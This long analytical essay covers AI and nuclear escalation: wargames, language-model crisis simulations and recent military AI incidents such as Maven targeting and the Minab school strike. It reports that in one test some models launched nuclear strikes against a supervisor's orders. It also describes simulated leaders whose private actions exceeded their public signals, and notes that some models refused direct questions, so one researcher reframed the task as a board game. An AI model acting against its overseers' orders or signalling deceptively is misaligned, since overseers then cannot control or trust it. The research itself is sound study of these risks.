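The danger in a crisis depends on how the opponent reacts, as well as on how much each side trusts its own software. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which players used autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also chose different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment.

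This is a form of brinkmanship. A commander who lets machines fire without human approval has given up some control, and an opponent who knows this has reason to back away. But the opponent cannot see a software setting from outside. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. A state could therefore frighten its opponent into pulling back, and its own machines could then misread the withdrawal.

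The wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed with uncrewed forces may not make a state look less committed to its ally. A single exploratory game cannot show whether the same players would have escalated with crewed forces. In any such game, the designers' assumptions about how the machines behave also affect how quickly the conflict escalates. RAND recommended wargaming further scenarios.

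In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a crisis game for its study *Algorithmic Stability*. The players were 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security, and the crisis was between two fictional nuclear powers over a small ally. To try to provide a comparison, CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival had. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated from a territorial dispute to limited strikes and then to large conventional attacks on warning radars, satellites and bomber bases.

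The two groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, pressure and force, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. They differed significantly only in the last round, when the players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose a stronger conventional response, arguing for "escalating to de-escalate" to offset what they did not know. CSIS interprets the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

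The results are too weak to support that conclusion. With about 15 players in each group, a researcher comparing one yes-or-no choice would miss a rise from 25% to 50% about 70% of the time. CSIS also made at least six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. The finding about unknown capabilities therefore justifies a larger study, but not yet a change in policy. The experiment also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, and neither group had to decide whether to believe an AI adviser of its own.

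The players' discussions are more informative than the statistics because they show specific ways in which experienced people might escalate inadvertently, which a survey about trust would have missed. Players who wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft worried that the rival's automated warning system might classify the flights as preparation for an attack, but sent them anyway because they needed the information. Some wanted to attack the part of the enemy's network that supported decisions, to slow the crisis down. Others objected that cutting communications would leave the enemy's algorithms working from outdated information and giving worse advice.

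Some exercises now use AI as the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's NSI, describes a wargame about a NATO conflict in the Arctic in which AI played Russia. The wargame was meant to evaluate the AI as an adversary, not to study how officers use AI advice.

### From players to leaders

Experiments are best at showing how people behave with a tool. When researchers assign advice at random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the advice. That difference may also appear outside the laboratory, even if the exact percentages change. For example, studies of many tasks besides military ones have found that people miss what a reliable aid fails to flag. Designers of warning systems can use this finding to decide how often to test operators with simulated errors.

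The studies are much weaker evidence of how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. A participant who misidentifies an aircraft in a survey loses nothing, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade for taking part. No experiment can recreate the belief that one's family is about to die. Presidents also have advisers, domestic rivals and perhaps only minutes to decide, and they may never see the software whose output shaped the briefing.

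Organisations also shape trust in ways that tests of individuals miss. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the people who wrote the procedures. Before 2003, the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system too much. Lushenko adds that soldiers may use AI partly because their superiors expect it, whatever their private views. Officers don't face this pressure when they answer a survey alone.

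It is unclear whether real danger would make people more or less likely to accept a computer's advice. The Patriot and Vincennes crews both believed they were under attack and fired. The Patriot crew, which had about a minute to act and feared an incoming missile, accepted the computer's mistake. The Vincennes crew, also under extreme stress, rejected correct information from its computer.

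## Simulated crises played by language models

Some researchers have replaced the officers in wargames with language models. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost, so a researcher can change one detail and see what difference it makes. But the results describe the models and the rules of the game, and applying them to a real crisis requires a further argument.

### The first simulations

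Most later work builds on an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in full in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One model played all eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A language model then described the consequences, which became the starting point for the next day. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times in each of three scenarios.

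All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the violent and nuclear actions as rare outliers that appeared with most of the models. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained on human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward it for the kind those people prefer.

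Lamparth and colleagues (2024) added a human comparison by having national security experts and language models play the same fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Players first decided how to use a new autonomous weapon, for instance whether to let it fire automatically. They then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to recommend a response. The game had no nuclear options. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

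Developers have long since replaced the models in both experiments, so the exact rates no longer matter much. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* reports similar results from a 2025 test of 12 newer models, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and one has more warheads while the other has a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns, with the same steps in every turn.

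1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a public signal and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further. A large enough lead ended the game.
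5. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which raised it by one to three steps. Only the player that suffered the accident knew it was one.

The table gives the rates from the paper. "Signalling" covers alerts, deployments and test explosions, and "tactical use" means that a model's action was at least as escalatory as a limited nuclear strike.

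| Level reached | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | three cases | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose strategic war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action. The rates for tactical use may therefore also include some accidents.

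Press coverage has confused some of these figures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is right that both sides signalled in 95% of games, but the rate of tactical use was also 95%, and readers can easily confuse the two. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games, which is close to the average of the three models' separate rates. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports that in 86% of games the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported, but 86% is the share of games with a random accident, which the models did not choose.

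Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever picked one, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. By one count in the paper, opponents de-escalated after 4 of 28 actions at or above the level of tactical use, and by another they did so 18% of the time. Public signals did not reliably predict the models' actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them in 60–70% of cases at higher levels.

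### The effect of a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which victory went to whoever held more territory. Half of those twelve ended well before the deadline because one side had already gained a winning lead. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak of escalation rose from moving tactical weapons forward in open-ended games to between threatening cities and a final warning in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

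In a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then carried out a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had often threatened stronger action than it took, and Gemini cited this when it predicted a conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical strikes, which an accident turned into strategic war.

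This fits the earlier formula, in which a state's threshold for striking first falls as W, its expected loss without a nuclear war, grows. A deadline raises W by turning a likely defeat into a certain one. But the games made last-minute escalation less risky than it would be in a real crisis, because play stopped at the deadline and the loser could not retaliate the next day.

Payne acknowledges that the scenarios differed between games with and without deadlines. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while in some of the games with deadlines the players were told that they faced destruction. The samples are also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a gap in win rates at least this wide would still appear about 6% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in its nuclear use. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated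 in early runs of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. These runs and the mineral race, where the prompt did not mention survival, make it likely that the deadline itself mattered.

### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's scoring gave the models good reason to use nuclear weapons. Territory went to whichever side had escalated further, and the scale put an all-out conventional war at 100 and a limited nuclear strike at 450, so a player that stayed conventional would lose territory to one that did not. Threats against cities counted for much less until a player had used a nuclear weapon. A concession could only lose territory, and deaths did not affect the score. Some prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

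League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game with fewer such incentives. Models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, setting their own aims and describing their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The states made some nuclear demonstrations but found ways out of the crisis without war. They did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

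League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause the escalation. They are responding to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which attributes it to training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version of the game only a few times, and they admit they cannot tell whether the objective or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's.

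The two explanations are compatible. A model might have learned mostly coercive ways to win a crisis and still use them only when told to win. On the present evidence, the instruction looks like the stronger influence, because League and Dawson got both outcomes after changing little else. Other simulations also suggest that the design matters. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes games in which nuclear use was usually limited and most ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining, whereas 86% of games in Payne's tournament ended in a knockout.

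### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's tournament with newer models, but two studies from August 2026 tested somewhat newer models on simpler questions. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend one of a fixed set of actions. They varied the deciding country and the wording of the pressures, and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

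In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. These rates are shares of answers, whereas Payne's 95% is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once, and at 10% the figure would be 96%. Payne's models chose tactical nuclear use or above in perhaps 4–11% of their decisions, compared with under 2% of answers in the escalation scenarios, and Payne's scoring could explain much of that gap.

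The same model often gave different advice when asked again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Advice also varied by country. Averaged over the models, a nuclear threat or strike made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference between countries may be sensible, because states have different doctrines. For example, the model cited China's no-first-use policy in a quarter of the written explanations they reviewed with China in the deciding role.

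Gemini gave the most consistent advice in the escalation scenarios, but that advice was not always cautious. It recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in which one state has nuclear weapons, the other cannot retaliate, and launching always wins. When the armed state was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in every language. It was restrained in Payne's open-ended games, which suggests that its restraint there depended on the set-up.

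Touchent attributes the effect to the language of reasoning. With the prompt in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. But the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40%. An instruction unrelated to strategy can thus matter more than the strategic situation, which is a serious problem for certifying a model as safe for advice.

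### Changing the prompt and settings

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation using methods available to any user. They partly repeated the experiment of Rivera and colleagues, using only its neutral scenario and one small model, Mistral-7B. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. In separate runs, they gave the model a short summary of research on escalation, told it to think about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others, or told it to think about de-escalation.

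| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero from an average of 0.08 per nation per simulation, or about six across the ten original runs. By the last day, the instruction and the lowest temperature setting had each cut the score by about 40%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

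The experiment shows that escalation is not a fixed property of a model. Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, expecting it to escalate more readily than the models in the original study. It is less clear that the changes would improve a model's advice. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Lowering the temperature mainly makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is cautious. Users can also ask for victory instead of de-escalation, and a government in a confrontation may well want to.

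Asking a model each question several times is a better remedy for inconsistent advice, because staff would see when its answers differ. Jensen and colleagues recommend this for testing models, along with shuffling the order of the options. Staff advising a leader could do the same, although in a crisis they might not have time to compare the answers.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

The simulations differ from a real crisis in ways that could make models look either more or less dangerous than they are. Models may treat the stakes as fictional, which they are. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so a model that launches in the game might refuse to in a real crisis. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Jacobs, raises the more troubling possibility that models may not understand stakes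 as people do.

Fixed lists of options could also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues tested this by rerunning some prompts with a "none of the above" option, which the models chose in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all scenarios, most of the alternatives the models then proposed resembled an option already on the list, usually with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The lists therefore seem to have left out some detail but not badly misrepresented what the models would recommend.

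A bigger problem is that neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same task. League and Dawson note that wargames strongly bias human players towards action, so people playing for territory under Payne's rules might also have used nuclear weapons freely. Without a human comparison, the 95% figure cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that wargames are valuable because they produce data about people, including the assumptions players bring from their careers.

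A language model is also far more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could still contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots and overwhelming them with information. Single-question tests are closer to the adviser's role than Payne's games, since planners give leaders several courses of action to compare. But these tests leave out the leader, who might reject a recommended threat or keep asking the same question until the model gives an answer they like. Whether people check such advice depends partly on automation bias, which simulations without people cannot measure.

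### Generative AI in planning

Some writers on nuclear strategy think generative AI could make crises less stable even if no model ever recommends a launch. It can produce detailed, vivid accounts of how a crisis might unfold, and planners who use them only to explore possibilities may come to treat them as forecasts. In their view, this could make unlikely paths to nuclear war seem normal, give false certainty about an opponent's intentions, and create feedback loops in which each side's forecasts influence the other's behaviour.

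The simulations provide partial evidence for the first of these effects. Planners who see the same nuclear scenario many times may begin to treat it as likely, regardless of the historical record. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about models that readily recommend nuclear threats. Models also play the opponent in exercises, as in NSI's game with NATO defence attachés in November 2025, so a model that escalates too readily could give officers a false picture of the enemy. But no experiment described here tested whether reading such scenarios makes people more willing to accept nuclear use. A researcher could test this quite easily with officers.

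One worry is that software will misread intentions by labelling an ambiguous act as hostile, and that leaders will believe it. In 2025, Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but a model might have classified the attack as mere aggression. Payne's models did misjudge each other. Gemini tended to predict more aggression than it met, while GPT-5.2 tended to predict less, and Claude's errors roughly cancelled out. Several of the worst mistakes came from underestimating an opponent. These results support the concern about false certainty better than the prediction that software will consistently overestimate hostility.

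Payne's tournament is most relevant to feedback loops, because two models responded to each other for many turns. When Claude played itself, it crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The games had different scenarios, so they cannot show which model is safer, but they show that a loop between two models does not have to escalate. In a real crisis, the loop would also pass through people, who could slow it down. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

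## Military AI in recent wars and confrontations

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as including parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely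 and found the error.

The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first, because officers received a document in a format they normally trust, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. This is a more basic problem than the one raised by players in the State Department's tabletop exercise, who had complained that officials do not know how much to doubt an algorithm. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that different parts of the US government use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking their output.

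One of CNN's four anonymous sources probably overstated the danger in saying the report "almost started a war". In 1993 Washington wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and the accusation led to a bitter diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier, because the crew might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have intervened. The incident CNN reported is still the clearest public case of an AI error moving one nuclear power towards using force against another, and it involved neither an autonomous weapon nor a nuclear system.

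### Maven in the war on Iran

For some time before the war, the American armed forces had used AI to find targets. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then made the first public statement that AI had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

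The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, helped them strike these targets. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies targets and recommends weapons.

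Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Reports differ on what Claude did. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not create targets directly but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest.

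Central Command's chief, Admiral Cooper, said that AI did hours or days of planners' work in seconds. But older work also contributed a good deal to the number of strikes on the first day. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the United States had compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, and the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving ones. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets American forces would have hit without AI.

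The first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A nuclear-armed government watching this would have reason to fear losing its own leaders before they could give an order, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. It might respond by delegating launch authority, whether AI or a human informant had found Khamenei.

The months that followed weaken the case that fast targeting can disarm an opponent. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had no nuclear weapons and its attacker could return day after day, whereas an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to succeed almost at once. The comparison is rough, since Iran could repair and replace weapons during the war, and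 the surviving weapons may include many that a disarming strike would not have needed to destroy.

The war may still have strengthened belief in such strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. A government that made this mistake about a nuclear rival would overestimate its chance of disarming that rival with a first strike. Iran's experience after the first month ought to correct that mistake, but leaders may remember the war's first day better than what followed.

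AI also exposed the attacker's military movements. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) records that Chinese companies used AI to track American troops and equipment and published the results, partly for profit, and that Washington asked for a halt to the distribution of satellite images. In a crisis between the United States and China, Washington might not believe that such a company was acting on its own. Companies could also publicise an ordinary precaution, such as moving bombers to other bases, within hours, along with their guesses about what it means.

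### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while UN and Iranian officials quoted by Military Times counted at least 168 dead. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off from it some time between 2013 and 2016.

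An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main American targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

People close to the investigation have blamed different things:

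- In March 2026 officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officers told Albergotti much the same, and Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented it, since software can compare old and new satellite images and a simple internet search would have found the school.
- In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The software used to develop targets contained such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).
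- Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they also blame cuts in the staff who work to protect civilians, and President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nobody has shown its software to be at fault, according to Hindustan Times. After the strike, the company built tools to look for the kind of inconsistency that reviewers had missed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, although lawmakers say investigators submitted a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent.

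Most of these explanations are compatible. People produced the wrong record, and it was not caught because they were rushed. The explanations conflict mainly over whether software warned anybody. CNN's sources say that it did, while Bloomberg's describe staff waiting for a warning that Maven did not give, though the two may be talking about different tools. Palantir's defence is reasonable as far as it goes, but if Maven was never meant to find faulty intelligence, staff who expected it to do so left nobody doing that job. Skitka and colleagues found the same tendency to rely on software for warnings in their 1999 experiment.

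Defense One (2026) takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it, even though Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. At an hour per target, 42 people each working two 12-hour shifts could have checked 1,000 targets. But even a careful reviewer would have needed the analyst's note or a recent image to compare with an old one. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had a separate source of information to hand and used it. Such a source also existed for Minab, but it was not on the computer where it was needed.

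Outdated targeting records would be more dangerous between nuclear powers. Some Chinese bases house both nuclear and conventional missile brigades, and a unit can change its role or move to a new site. If an American database still listed a nuclear brigade as conventional, planners could attack part of China's deterrent without knowing it. With faster targeting, more outdated records would be used before anyone rechecked them.

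Military Times also reports Pentagon figures showing that Maven identifies objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures matter little for Minab, where the target was a fixed address on a list. They are more relevant to the search for mobile missile launchers, although they quickly become outdated as the software improves.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

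On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones that it had smuggled close to the bases in lorries. The targets included nuclear-capable bombers that Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) cites Operation Spider's Web as a case in which AI-assisted drone coordination went from prototype to battlefield within one campaign. By the account of Ukraine's security service, the drones had limited autonomy. Pilots controlled them over mobile phone networks, and if a drone lost its signal, software flew it along a planned route. People had chosen the targets long before the attack. The surprise came from smuggling the drones in, and AI mainly made the last part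 of their flight harder to jam.

Large aircraft parked in the open are also unusually easy for software to recognise. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. The success against bombers is therefore weak evidence that software could find missile launchers hidden under netting or in forests.

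President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, and on 6 June it did so with conventional weapons, firing hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities. No government reported a change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg nevertheless warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raises the risk, because the attacker cannot know how the other side will react.

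SIPRI notes that Russia reserves the option to use nuclear weapons first against a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones. Its published doctrine mentions attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Losing ten or twenty bombers did not come close to doing that, because Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines. The war was also more than three years old, Moscow knew who had attacked and why, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

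Russia's restraint is evidence that a conventional attack on nuclear-capable forces need not cause nuclear escalation, but it is weaker evidence about a crisis between Russia and the United States. If drones came out of lorries beside Russian bomber bases during such a crisis, Russian leaders would have to consider that the raid might be the start of a larger strike, and they might not know for hours who had sent the drones.

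### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Both sides used large numbers of drones, for the first time in fighting between two nuclear-armed states. India sent Israeli-made Harop drones, which can home in on radar signals without further orders, against Pakistani air defences. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in one night, perhaps to locate Indian defences.

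When a drone attacks a radar, the radar's operators cannot tell whether the attack is part of a limited exchange or is clearing the way for aircraft and missiles, and they have little time to work it out. SIPRI points out that missiles fired between neighbouring states arrive sooner, which increases the pressure to respond, although fear of radioactive fallout on a state's own territory may reduce that pressure.

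AI's part in the fighting between India and Pakistan is harder to establish. According to Kreps, India deployed Akashteer, a network that uses AI to coordinate its air defences, in 2024, before it had fully codified the procedures for using it. The Indian government credits Akashteer with great success against Pakistani drones and missiles, but outsiders lack the data to check this. Indian officers have also said that AI helped them combine intelligence and assess threats. No public evidence shows that software chose the targets that mattered most for escalation. On the last day, India struck one of these targets, Nur Khan, an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

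Drones may have helped to limit the fighting between India and Pakistan, since shooting one down kills nobody and its owner can accept the loss quietly. They may equally have spread it, because each side could attack places it would not have risked sending pilots to. The fighting grew more serious each day until the ceasefire, but more because of India's missiles and Pakistan's reply than because of drones. The case neither supports nor undermines the fear of a flash war, because no public account describes the two sides' automated systems reacting to each other.

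### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

An intruder who wants to read the messages on a network and one who wants to shut it down both first have to get in, avoid detection, map the system and leave a route back. A defender who finds an intruder at that stage usually cannot tell which they intend to do.

Staff who found an intruder in a nuclear warning system would normally remove it and investigate. In a crisis, they would also have to consider whether the enemy was about to cut off their warnings. A government that expects to lose its warning or communications expects to suffer more if it waits, which raises L and lowers its threshold for striking first. It could also delegate launch authority, or break into the enemy's systems to find out what was happening, and the break-in would cause the same fear on the other side.

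Wrong guesses about who is behind a cyberattack predate modern AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

AI is making intrusions more common. CyberScoop (November 2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at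 least October, Newsweek (December 2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

Nuclear command networks are much better protected than most of the infrastructure the FBI has warned about, so its warnings are not evidence that anyone can now break into them. The warnings do matter for how a defender would interpret an intrusion, because when criminals can attack as persistently as an intelligence service, the skill of an attack reveals less about who was behind it. An AI agent sent to collect files could also enter a system that its operator never meant to touch. However, officers who see intrusions every week have less reason to treat any one of them as the start of a war.

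SIPRI warns that attackers could also target the AI itself by corrupting a system so that it misjudges threats, disabling it at a crucial moment, or extracting data that reveals where forces are. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is working on AI for the cyber security of nuclear command, although nuclear uses in general have lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. Cyber defence looks like one of the safer uses of AI near nuclear weapons, since removing an intruder early leaves less activity that could be misread later.

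### Fabricated speeches

In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered it with a real one. In June 2023 hackers made radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a fake speech in which Putin announced a Ukrainian invasion, martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin denied it the same day.

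During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an AI-altered video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. It reached hundreds of thousands of viewers, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. Most of the false material was simpler, such as old footage, video game clips and invented television reports. The fakes probably inflamed the public more than they misled commanders, who had radar and their own pilots' reports. They could still have narrowed leaders' choices, because a government finds it harder to stop fighting when its voters believe it is winning.

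A fake aimed at the other side's leaders would be more dangerous. Suppose that, at the height of a crisis, a fake video shows one side's president announcing a nuclear strike on the other. Missiles between India and Pakistan take only minutes to arrive, and a foreign ministry might need longer than that to issue a credible denial. With the speech in mind, the other side's warning officers might read a doubtful radar signal as confirmation.

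The weight leaders should give such a video depends on how common fakes are. If the chance of attack is 1 in 100, a leader about to attack would announce it 1 time in 10, and a fake announcement appears in 1 crisis in 100, then seeing an announcement raises the chance of attack to about 10%. If cheap AI made fakes ten times as common, the chance would rise only to about 2%. Leaders who understood this would be harder to fool, but they would also have to discount genuine speeches, including promises that no attack was coming. They would then lose one of the quickest ways to calm a crisis.

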